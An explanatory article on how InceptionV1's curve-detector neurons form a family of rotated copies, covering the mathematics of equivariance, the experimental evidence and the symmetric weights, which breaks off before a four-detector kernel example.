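# Rotated Copies of Curve Detectors in Convolutional Networks: Equivariance That Is Learned, Not Built In

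## What does it mean for a set of curve detectors to be equivariant to rotation?

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images with many small learned detectors, called neurons. Training gradually adjusts the weights of these detectors using many example images. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported finding neurons that respond to curved lines in every vision model they had explored in detail. The best-studied case is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Ten neurons in one of its early layers detect the same curve at different angles, and both the neurons and the weights that build them look like rotated copies of a single design. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, and nothing in its architecture ties the weights of one neuron to those of another. Researchers call this pattern learned, or naturally occurring,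 equivariance.

### Layers, neurons and kernels

A colour image is a stack of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids, called channels, and produces a new stack. Each output channel belongs to one neuron: the layer applies the same detector at every position of the image and records the responses in a grid, the neuron's feature map. For every input channel the neuron has a kernel, a small grid of weights, for example 5×5. At a given position the layer lays each kernel over the matching patch of its channel, multiplies weights by values and adds up the results, plus a constant called the bias. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the general rule. With p for the position, u for an offset within the kernel and c for the input channel, it comes to

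z(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_u K_c(u) · x_c(p + u)

Activity at a given spot excites the neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative z with zero, so a neuron's output is either positive or zero.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers with weights and sorts photographs of 224×224 pixels into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The early layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, with 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons respectively. The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b, which applies each neuron at 28×28 positions.

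The 5×5 kernels that researchers display for the curve detectors in mixed3b are a simplification. Between mixed3a and these neurons, the network first reduces the number of channels and then applies the larger kernels. The displayed kernels are the product of these two steps and leave out the ReLU between them.

### Why a curve has 360 degrees of orientation

The curve detectors of mixed3b respond to curved lines and curved boundaries. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) puts the radius at around 60 pixels, though the neurons tolerate a wide range. Their responses depend strongly on the curve's orientation and only a little on brightness, texture or colour. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, its preferred orientation, and its response falls off gradually as the curve rotates away from that angle. For the neuron that Cammarata and colleagues examined most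 closely, curves about 45 degrees off give a pre-ReLU activation z near zero, and curves further off give the most negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero.

A curve's orientation here means the direction in which it bulges. An arch bulges upwards, and a half turn makes it bulge downwards, so its orientations repeat only after a full turn of 360 degrees. A straight line looks the same after a half turn, so its orientations repeat after 180 degrees. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes some sets of detectors that wrap around at 180 degrees, such as those for edges and lines, and detectors for hatched textures that wrap around at 90. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the 2020 paper the observation that certain families of curve-detecting neurons wrap around at 180 degrees, but the ten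 neurons in mixed3b do not. Curve detectors in the earlier layers conv2d2 and mixed3a come closest, because they also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way.

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents with a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A *feature family* is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The ten curve detectors are a family whose members vary in orientation. The same network has other families, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a set of them that, like the curve detectors, together span the full 360 degrees.

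### Invariance, equivariance and the case of translation

Suppose someone transforms an image, by shifting it or turning it. If a network's response stays the same, the response is invariant to that transformation. If the response changes, but in a fixed way that depends only on the transformation, it is equivariant. In symbols, a function f is equivariant when

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every image x and every transformation g in some group. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the collection; the rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are an example. The formula hides a subtlety, because g does different things on its two sides. On the left it acts on pixels and on the right it acts on responses. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, keep the two apart by writing T for the action on the input and T′ for the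 action on the output. All they require is that each respects combination, so that doing g after h has the same effect as doing the combined transformation at once. Invariance is then the special case in which T′ leaves everything alone.

Equivariant responses keep information about how parts are arranged, which is useful for recognising shapes. If the detectors for the parts of a face were invariant, they would respond the same way wherever an eye or a mouth appeared, and a later layer would have no information about whether the parts were in the right arrangement.

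Translation, a plain shift of the image, is the standard example, and convolution guarantees it. Shift every input channel by t, so that the value at p is now x_c(p − t). The rule for z gives

b + Σ_c Σ_u K_c(u) · x_c(p − t + u) = z(p − t)

which is the old feature map shifted by t. The layer applies the same kernels everywhere, so a curve that moves to the right takes its response with it.

Even for shifts, the guarantee has exceptions. It can fail at the edges, where a shift moves pixels out of the picture. Many layers also skip positions, and *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that a layer with a stride of s positions is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. InceptionV1 halves its resolution three times before mixed3b, from 224 positions a side to 28, so one step in mixed3b corresponds to eight pixels of the image, and only shifts by multiples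 of eight pixels carry over exactly. For other shifts, aliasing (the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely) breaks the equivariance. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces this problem to the regular layers of most convolutional networks.

### Rotation, and what the 2020 formulation adds

Convolution gives no such guarantee for rotation. Turn the image by a rotation R, so that the value at p is now x_c(R⁻¹p), and put this into the rule. After a change of variable the response at p is

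b + Σ_c Σ_v K_c(Rv) · x_c(R⁻¹p + v)

The position has rotated, as it should, but so has the kernel, since K_c(Rv) is the original kernel rotated in the opposite direction. A neuron's response to the rotated image is therefore the response that a different neuron, one with this oppositely rotated kernel, would have given to the original image. If the layer contains no such neuron, the responses to the two images need not be related in any simple way.

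Cohen and Welling noted in 2016 that if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of the same filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant, although no single map is. Their formula applies to a layer whose input channels keep their order when the image rotates, as colour channels do. Deeper in a network, the input channels may themselves be rotated copies of one another. Rotating a filter then means moving its kernels between input channels as well as rotating each kernel.

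When an image is rotated, each feature map in an ideal family of curve detectors rotates too, and the activations move from one detector's map to another's. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) describes the same two changes for networks that have the symmetry built in. If we look at a single position and rotate the image about it, that position stays fixed, so the only change there is the exchange of activations between neurons.

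That is how Olah and colleagues stated the case for curves. At one position the family gives a list of ten responses,

f(x) = (curve₁(x), curve₂(x), …, curve₁₀(x))

and g is one of ten rotations, the group that mathematicians write as Z₁₀. On the image, g turns the picture about the position. On the list, g rearranges the entries, so that each response passes to the neuron whose preferred orientation lies further round by the same angle. They wrote that this satisfies the definition "at least approximately".

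### An ideal family of eight

This example uses eight detectors instead of ten to make the arithmetic easier. Their preferred orientations are exactly 45 degrees apart, their responses have the same shape, and the curve at the chosen position is oriented a little past 90 degrees. The numbers below are invented.

| Preferred orientation | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
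| Response to the image | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response after a 90° turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The quarter turn moved every response two places along. A second quarter turn would move them two more, for the same total of four places as a half turn. A full turn moves them eight places, back to where they began. In general, a turn of 45m degrees gives detector k the response that detector k − m had before, counting around the circle.

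The eight responses sum to 15 both before and after the rotation. Any quantity that ignores the order of the entries, such as their sum or maximum, is invariant to these rotations, so a later layer can obtain invariance from an equivariant family by adding up its responses. It cannot recover equivariance from the sum alone, because the sum does not determine the angle of the curve.

If the curve turns by 22.5 degrees instead, it lies between the orientations of the 90-degree and 135-degree detectors, which might respond with 6 and 8 while the others are near zero. These values are not a rearrangement of 2, 9 and 4. The responses still change in an orderly way, but eight detectors satisfy the permutation rule for only eight rotations.

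### Where the real family departs from the definition

Ten detectors could follow the rule exactly only if they were 36 degrees apart and had equally shaped responses, but their spacing in InceptionV1 is uneven. *Curve Detectors* showed two large gaps in the range of orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported curve features whose orientations fall between those of the neurons. The 2020 article on equivariance calls such absences "holes" and adds that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest. It also uses the word "equivariance" for sets with less structure than a group, such as short-snouted and long-snouted versions of a dog-head detector. The word is closer to an analogy there, because no operation on the pixels turns one snout into the other.

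The pixel grid causes a separate difficulty, because only quarter turns map a square grid onto itself. At any other angle the software has to interpolate, which blurs the picture slightly and loses its corners. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the effect on images of handwritten digits with no network involved. They used a similarity score that equals 1 when rotation preserves all the resemblances among the images. Quarter turns scored exactly 1, and other angles fell short by about 0.0001. The score detects this kind of damage poorly. A measure of error that takes the correct transformation into account was 100 to 1,000 times larger than that shortfall.

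The square pixel grid also prevents a family of ten detectors from being exactly equivariant to all the rotations in Z₁₀. If the detectors are evenly spaced, a 36-degree turn should shift their responses by one place, but neither an image nor a 5×5 kernel can be rotated by 36 degrees exactly on the grid. A quarter turn is exact on the grid, but it would shift the responses by two and a half places, which is not a permutation. Other than the identity, only the half turn is exact on the grid and also permutes the responses. Equivariance to Z₁₀ is therefore an idealisation that even a perfect set of ten neurons could only approach.

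### Equivariance without copies

Permuted copies are one of several ways a network can be equivariant. A single Sobel filter, a classic edge filter that measures the difference in brightness between left and right, is equivariant to half turns without a rotated partner. Rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps left and right, so the filter's output keeps its size and flips its sign. Schlesinger and colleagues ran such a filter over all 65,536 possible 4×4 black-and-white images and scored how well the outputs for an image and its rotated version determine each other. The score was a perfect 1 for half turns and about 0.2 for quarter turns.

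A ReLU would break this, because it sets negative numbers to zero. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the pair (1, 1) as an example. A half turn makes it (−1, −1), which the ReLU then changes to (0, 0), whereas applying the ReLU first and the half turn second gives (−1, −1). Permutations avoid this problem because the ReLU treats each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the entries change places before or after the ReLU is applied.

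A layer could also represent a curve's strength a and angle θ with two numbers, a cos θ and a sin θ, each encoded by a combination of neurons. Rotating the image by any angle would rotate the vector (a cos θ, a sin θ) by the same angle. The layer would therefore be equivariant to every rotation without having a detector for any particular orientation.

Equivariance is hard to test inside a network because, as Schlesinger and colleagues point out, we usually don't know in advance how a hidden layer's responses should transform. The curve family is easier to test because the 2020 formulation specifies this transformation. When a curve rotates, the activity should shift to the neuron whose preferred orientation is rotated by the same angle.

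## How do we know that these neurons detect the same curve at different orientations?

We need evidence that each of the ten neurons detects curves, and also that the neurons are copies of one another apart from their orientation. Ten neurons could all respond to curves and still differ in the radius or contrast that excites them most. Even if they were perfect rotated copies, they could be detecting sharp corners or the edges of shadows instead of curves.

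In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues tested both claims by showing images to InceptionV1 and recording its neurons' responses. Much of their work covers a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), because some of the experiments took a lot of manual labour. Those findings extend to the other nine neurons only if the ten are rotated copies of one another. They tested this most directly by rotating photographs and recording the responses of all ten neurons.

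### Making images that excite a neuron

Feature visualization looks for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, by repeatedly changing the image's pixels in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation. When Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detectors, they got curves every time. They then added a term that favors images that differ from one another, and still got curves.

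Visualizations are evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. In photographs, curves come with other things, such as wheels and shadows, and a neuron could be responding to those. But everything in a visualization is there because it made the neuron fire more, as Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Zoom In*. The result with the diversity term is also evidence against the neurons having a second function. By contrast, a later layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that researchers call polysemantic because it responds to several different things (cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars), and its visualizations contain parts of all three.

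The pictures also show bright, opposite colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines that stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues named this pattern of lines "combing" and found it in curve detectors from many models. They offered several explanations, such as the spokes on wheels and the marks around clock rims, but didn't settle on one.

A visualization shows only what makes a neuron respond most strongly. A neuron that responds most strongly to curves might still respond weakly to something else most of the time. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raised a broader doubt. It described a "fooling circuit", which processes visualizations and natural images along different paths, so that the visualizations give no information about how the network processes photographs. It then looked for signs of different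 processing in an ordinary InceptionV1. Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, the activations for photographs of a class differed from those for visualizations of that class about as much as they differed from those for photographs of other classes. These visualizations were for units in the last layer, which is much further from the pixels than mixed3b. The result may therefore not apply to curve detectors, but it is still a good reason to look at photographs as well.

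### Sorting photographs by hand

Across ImageNet, the activation of 3b:379 before the ReLU averages about −200, and the neuron fires in about 11% of cases. Most of these activations are weak, and stronger ones are exponentially rarer. Cammarata and colleagues drew random images from each level of activation. Images with the strongest activations contained curves much like the neuron's visualization. Those with weak activations tended to have imperfect curves, too flat or slightly off in orientation. Images with activations around zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs.

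Many of the top images were of clocks, which excited the neuron because they have round rims. To check whether it was detecting curves or clocks, the researchers calculated which inputs were responsible for its response to a given image. They multiplied the activation of each mixed3a neuron at each position by the weight that connects it to 3b:379. If we ignore the ReLU, which the displayed kernels leave out, the product is that input's contribution to the response. They then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into a picture, which showed the curves in the image.

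Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation. He sorted them into four groups:

- **Curve:** a curve at about the orientation of the neuron's visualization, across most of the width of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
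- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's visualization.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with some exceptions. Cammarata had labeled a good number of the images that excited the neuron as having neither a curve nor an imperfect curve. When the researchers made attribution pictures for these, many turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed. After looking at so many curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. This explanation is plausible, but the attribution pictures aren't an independent check. They show the inputs to which 3b:379 gives most weight, and many of those inputs are line and curve detectors, so the pictures would tend to look curved anyway.

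The rarity of strong activations also causes a statistical problem. In a plot of how often each activation level occurs, strong activations are too few to see. The neuron is silent or barely active in so many cases that most of the dataset's curves appear to be among them, even though curves make up only a small fraction of those cases. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They decided against publishing a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of a detector's detections that are correct against the share of real cases it finds, because labelling errors in the silent cases could have dominated the result.

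They used the contribution to expected value instead. The expected value of the neuron's output a is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of output a, and each level of activation contributes a · p(a) to the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's output is 0 in 890 cases out of 1,000, 10 in another 100 cases and 200 in the last 10. The total is 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000, and the ten strongest cases supply two thirds of it despite being 1% of the cases. This gives more weight to the activations that have the largest effect on later layers. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected value.

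Cammarata and colleagues thought the remaining 45% was consistent with labelling errors and with noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but the figure alone can't rule out that some of it comes from another function. *Zoom In* says that its arguments do not fully exclude a secondary stimulus, but that any such stimulus would have to be rare or cause only weak activations.

### Drawing the curves

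Photographs aren't labeled with the orientation or curvature of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues rendered simple curves at many orientations and curvatures. They plotted a neuron's responses as a heatmap, with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other. Some of the rendered curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on the dataset. These curves had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's visualization.

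The region of strong response in the heatmap is roughly a triangle, because the neuron responds to nearly straight curves in a narrow range of orientations and to tighter curves in a wider range. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels but only about 29 degrees if its radius is 120. A tighter curve therefore contains a wider range of orientations, and some part of it is more likely to match the orientation the neuron detects.

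The neuron responds weakly to a straight edge within a narrow range of orientations. It might therefore respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation, so the researchers tested angles made of two straight arms that meet at a point. The heatmap showed two thin lines of activation, and along each line, one arm of the angle is aligned with a tangent of the neuron's curve. The response was strongest where these two lines of activation met, which is where the angle looks most like the neuron's curve. The researchers then gradually rounded the shape from a sharp angle to a smooth arc, and the strongest response rose at every step. Filling the shapes in or colouring them made little difference.

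These drawings are the best evidence that the neurons detect curves in general. The photographs show that strong activations come with curves, and the drawings show that many kinds of curves excite the neuron even with nothing else in the picture. The drawings also help test whether the neurons are rotated copies of each other. If they are, one neuron's heatmap should look like another's when shifted along the orientation axis.

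### Rotating photographs while recording the family

To test directly whether the curve detectors are rotated copies of each other, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs from the dataset that excite one detector, rotated them, and recorded how every detector responded at each angle. They plotted the responses as a joint tuning curve. A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. The joint version has the angle of rotation on the horizontal axis and one line for each neuron in the family.

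Suppose the neurons are perfect copies. They then share one tuning shape h, which is highest at zero, and neuron j differs from the others only in its preferred orientation p_j. If the curve in the photograph starts at orientation θ and the researchers rotate it by φ, neuron j responds with

r_j(φ) = h(θ + φ − p_j)

Every line in the plot then has the same bump in a different place, with the peak for neuron j at φ = p_j − θ. If a photograph has a curve at 90 degrees, a detector with a preferred orientation of 90 degrees peaks before any rotation, and one with a preferred orientation of 130 degrees peaks after a 40-degree rotation. If the neurons weren't copies, the bumps could differ in height or width, or some neurons might not respond to the photographs at any angle.

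The result was close to the ideal. Each neuron's response roughly followed a bell curve around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose, and together the neurons covered all orientations.

The researchers picked photographs that excite one particular neuron, without regard to the other neurons, and this selection strengthens the result. If the neighbouring neuron responds after a turn of 40 degrees, it must be responding to something that was already in those images, now at a new angle. This argument doesn't depend on what the neurons detect, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they detect curves, since a family of rotated corner detectors would produce the same plot. The evidence for curves has to come from the drawings and the hand labels.

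The test is also limited because it compares the neurons mainly on images that excite them strongly. Two neurons could have matching bumps on these images and still respond differently to a rare texture that the sample doesn't include.

### Radial tuning curves

Ten overlapping bumps on a horizontal axis are awkward to read, particularly because 0 and 360 degrees are the same orientation but sit at opposite ends. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also drew the tuning curves around a circle. In a radial tuning curve, the direction from the centre stands for the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance from the centre stands for the strength of the response. (The distance has nothing to do with the radius of the curve in the image.)

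A neuron that responds to one range of orientations appears as a single petal pointing towards its preferred orientation. A narrow petal means the neuron is selective. A neuron that responded equally to curves in every direction would appear as a circle around the centre. An ideal family of copies would look like a flower with identical, evenly spaced petals. The petals of the real family in mixed3b are similar in shape, but there are gaps between some of them.

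Liv Gorton repeated the tests with drawn curves in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and again plotted the neurons' responses as heatmaps and radial tuning curves. A widely used version of InceptionV1 for another software library had small errors in one type of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour, and Gorton found and corrected them before running the tests. Fel and colleagues also ran drawn curves through the network in 2026 and again found that each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations and that together the neurons cover the circle coarsely. The measurements are therefore repeatable, but all three groups studied the same network, so their agreement is not evidence about other networks.

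### Where the copies are imperfect

The heatmaps for drawn curves have ragged edges, which Cammarata and colleagues called wisps. A barely visible change in a curve can shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The researchers took this as a sign that the detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem as early as layer conv2d1, in neurons that respond to simple oriented edges.

This limits how exact the equivariance can be. The smooth bumps in a tuning curve describe the general trend, but the response to one particular image after a rotation of one degree may be well off that trend. It is harder to know what the wisps imply about whether the neurons are copies, because the pixel grid would make even identical detectors at different angles respond unevenly. To separate the grid's effect from real differences between the neurons, one would have to compare the wisps of neurons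 whose preferred orientations are a quarter turn or a half turn apart.

A second imperfection is that curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call this response an echo. On a radial tuning curve, it appears as a small petal opposite the main one. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and the echo is gone by mixed3b.

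| Layer | What the curve detectors respond to | Secondary responses |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small nested curves of increasing radius, or an edge with lines sticking out from it | Weak echo 180 degrees away |
| mixed3a | Curves, much as in mixed3b | Echo 180 degrees away |
| mixed3b | Curves with a wide range of radii | None |
| mixed4a | Mostly curved parts of particular kinds of object | At other angles, in at least one neuron |

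A family with echoes is still equivariant if every member has the same echo at the same distance from its main response, because each member is still a rotated copy of the others. But the echo makes a single response ambiguous, since weak activity could come from a faint curve facing one way or a strong curve facing the other.

The effect can be described with a Fourier series, which expresses a periodic function as a sum of waves. The n-th wave, or harmonic, completes n cycles over 360 degrees. Suppose a detector has a main response of height A and an echo of the same shape with height B, 180 degrees away. Shifting a harmonic by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged if n is even and flips its sign if n is odd, so the even harmonics are proportional to A + B and the odd ones to A − B. If the echo is one fifth as high as the main response, the even harmonics are 1.5 times as strong, relative to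 the odd ones, as they would be without it. If the two heights are equal, the odd harmonics vanish and the detector can't distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues explain families that repeat after 180 degrees this way, as neurons that depend mainly on the second harmonic of a shared representation of curves. The weak echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a would be a mild case of the same effect.

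The pattern begins to break down in mixed4a. Neuron 4a:406 looks at first like a detector for curves that bulge upwards, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from a slight angle. Cups in photographs are usually the right way up, so nine rotated versions of this detector would be less useful. Drawn stimuli can therefore show that a neuron responds to curves at some orientation without revealing that it is tuned to a particular kind of object.

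### Do other networks have curve families?

Two years before the work on InceptionV1, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) tested AlexNet, an older convolutional image classifier, for sensitivity to curves. V4 is an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway, where many neurons respond to a particular curvature in a particular part of an object's outline. The neuroscientists showed AlexNet 51 shapes that earlier researchers had used on monkeys, each at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images.

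For each unit in AlexNet they fitted a model in which the response is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(α − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here c is the curvature of a piece of the outline and α is its angular position around the centre of the shape. The fit yields the preferred curvature μ_c, the preferred position μ_a and the widths σ_c and σ_a. One unit in the second layer preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and the correlation between the model and its actual responses was 0.78. The model fitted many units about as well as it fits good examples of V4 neurons. Training was important for this, since in a network with random weights only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the upper range of the trained network.

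Some of these units were less like curve detectors than their fits suggested. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit in the second layer still responded at 87% of its maximum, but the ranking of the shapes by response strength had almost no correlation with the ranking at the centre. This unit responded most strongly to photographs containing lines at one orientation. Units in the third to fifth layers more often responded to parts of object outlines, such as the rounded lower edge of a dog's paw.

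The study supports the claim that classifiers learn to detect curved outlines, but it doesn't address whether the detectors are rotated copies of each other, because Pospisil and colleagues fitted each unit separately. Their results for the last layers hint that many units there aren't. Many of the units with the best curvature tuning in those layers responded to rounded tops or pairs of pointed ears, all facing roughly upwards, whereas a family of rotated copies would have faced in all directions. This fits what happens to the cups in mixed4a, where objects that have a usual way up begin to replace abstract curves.

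*Zoom In* displays curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three convolutional networks with different designs, next to those of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues also reported finding a few of the same low-level features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They described this evidence as "anecdotal" and said they had not yet invested enough in comparing models to give confident answers. The examples make it likely that curve detectors are common, but someone would have to repeat the tuning experiments in each network to establish that they come in rotated families.

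Later comparisons of many models have mostly not examined curve detectors. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models by how similarly each one represents different photographs of objects, and reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions. The dimensions that recurred most often across models mainly reflected the kind of object. Among the dimensions that people could interpret, those specific to a few models had more to do with colour, texture and other visual properties. This is at most weak evidence against universal low-level features, because the main analysis used the layer just before each model's output, where few traces of individual curves are likely to remain. Mahner and colleagues repeated part of the analysis at three earlier depths, but still with photographs of objects and without rotating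 anything.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to repeating the tuning experiments outside convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and exchanges information between all of them, instead of sliding small kernels across the image. Individual neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated features, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which express each layer's activity as a sum of a few learned feature directions. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 outside participants found these features easier to interpret than neurons.

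Several features in the second layer responded to curves. The researchers drew images with a curve in every patch, at various angles and curvatures, and plotted the responses as radial tuning curves. Each feature responded at a specific angle, and together the features spanned all angles, which the researchers called a form of rotational equivariance. They also looked at how curve features arise in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. In both, as in the first model, features for lines at different angles combine to form features for curves. Curve detectors therefore probably don't depend on convolution or on training a network to name objects.

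The evidence that the transformer's features are copies is weaker than for InceptionV1. For each angle, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* takes the highest response across all patches and curvatures, so a feature that responds to one curvature in one patch can produce the same petal as a feature that responds to many curvatures everywhere. Position does matter in the model's early layers. For example, one first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the grid of patches but misses it when it straddles several. The features could also cover every angle without being rotated copies of one another. The paper does not include an experiment like the one with rotated photographs, in which the images that excite one detector go on to excite its neighbours as they are turned.

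## How do the weights rotate with the feature?

InceptionV1 computes the curve detectors of mixed3b mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors, called early curves, in mixed3a. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the weights from the early curves to the mixed3b curve detectors and worked out directly from them how the network detects curves. These weights rotate with the preferred orientation from one mixed3b detector to the next.

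### From early curves to full curves

When an early detector and a full detector prefer the same orientation, the 5×5 kernel between them has strong positive weights along an arc, in the shape of the curve that the full detector responds to. The other weights are close to zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore fires most strongly when the early detector fires at several points along one curve. Olah and colleagues describe these points as "tangent curves" because at each point, the short curve that the early detector responds to lies along the longer one.

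If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If its orientation is close to the full detector's but not the same, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the two match better.

This last detail arises because a curve changes direction along its length, so no single early detector fits all of it equally well. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are eight pixels apart in the image, so the outer columns of a 5×5 kernel are 32 pixels apart. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through about 31 degrees over that distance. Each end is therefore rotated about 15 degrees from the middle, and an early detector rotated by the same amount in the same direction fits that end best.

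Two full detectors with different preferred orientations differ in which early detectors excite them and in which way the arc of positive weights points inside each kernel. Both differences correspond to the same angle of rotation. Olah and colleagues call a set of connections with this property an equivariant circuit.

### The symmetry as an equation

Let K_{a→b}(u) be the weight at offset u in the kernel from the early detector with preferred orientation a to the full detector with preferred orientation b. Let R_t be a rotation by the angle t. The symmetry is then

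K_{a→b}(u) = K_{a+t→b+t}(R_t u)

For example, suppose the full detector for right-bulging curves has a weight of 3 just to the right of the centre in its kernel from the early detector for right-bulging curves. The full detector for upward-bulging curves must then have a weight of 3 just above the centre in its kernel from the early detector for upward-bulging curves.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* gives the rule more generally as W_{a→b} = W_{T(a)→T(b)}, where T is a transformation of the neurons. In ordinary convolution, T is a shift, and the architecture enforces the rule by making the weight between two neurons depend only on their relative position. Some architectures also enforce the rule exactly for rotations, but in InceptionV1 the rotational version emerged from training and holds only approximately.

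These weights pass equivariance on from one layer to the next. Assume that the early family is equivariant, and rotate the image by t about some point. A curve that was at R_t⁻¹p is now at p, and its orientation has increased by t. The early responses x′ after the rotation are therefore

x′_a(p) = x_{a−t}(R_t⁻¹p)

A full detector adds up its inputs over all early orientations a and all offsets u. With β for the bias, because b now stands for an orientation, its response to the rotated image before the ReLU is

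z′_b(p) = β + Σ_a Σ_u K_{a→b}(u) · x_{a−t}(R_t⁻¹p + R_t⁻¹u)

The next step is to rename the terms of the sum. Put a = d + t and u = R_t v, which lists the same terms in a different order:

z′_b(p) = β + Σ_d Σ_v K_{d+t→b}(R_t v) · x_d(R_t⁻¹p + v)

By the symmetry, K_{d+t→b}(R_t v) equals K_{d→b−t}(v). Substituting this gives

z′_b(p) = β + Σ_d Σ_v K_{d→b−t}(v) · x_d(R_t⁻¹p + v) = z_{b−t}(R_t⁻¹p)

So detector b responds to the rotated image exactly as detector b − t responded to the original at the curve's position before the rotation. The full family is also equivariant.

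The ReLU acts on each number separately, so it preserves this equality. The next layer therefore also receives equivariant input, and the same argument applies to it.

The derivation depends on three conditions. All the full detectors must have the same bias. Rotating any detector's preferred orientation by t must give the preferred orientation of another detector in the same family. Rotating any offset in the kernel by t must also give another offset in the kernel, or the renamed sum would have different terms.

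The equation also applies to the line detectors, except that a and a + 180 refer to the same line detector. For t = 180, the equation therefore implies that one line detector connects to two opposite curve detectors through kernels that are half turns of each other. The two curves can be distinguished only by the positions at which the line detector fires.

### Could an equivariant layer have other weights?

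Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, asked how much freedom a network has if every layer is equivariant. They use a lemma about matrices. Suppose that A and B are invertible and that

ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x)

for every x. Then A and B are the same matrix, and it does nothing except reorder the entries of x and multiply them by positive numbers. If rotation acts linearly on a layer's responses, both before and after the ReLU, and the rule holds for all possible responses, it must therefore exchange neurons. The layer has to contain rotated copies, or neurons whose responses rotation leaves in place.

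The positive multipliers allow the copies to differ in strength. One curve detector could fire twice as strongly as its neighbours, and the next layer could compensate by halving the weights on its output. The learned kernels could then look unequal even though the calculation was exactly symmetric.

The lemma doesn't show that an equivariant network must have equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl give the extreme example of a network whose second layer multiplies everything by zero. Its output never changes, so the network is invariant whatever the first layer does. They also describe a more realistic exception, in which an important feature always appears in several orientations in the same image. A network could detect the feature in only one orientation and still give the same answer for the transformed image.

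### Four detectors a quarter turn apart

Olah and colleagues illustrate the curve circuit with four detectors at intervals of 90 degrees, where the kernels can be rotated exactly. Here 0° means a curve that bulges to the right, 90° upwards, 180° to the left and 270° downwards. Sixteen kernels connect four early detectors to four full ones.

Call the four kernels into the full 0° detector A, B, C and D, and write ρ for an anticlockwise quarter turn of a whole kernel. The symmetry determines the other twelve:

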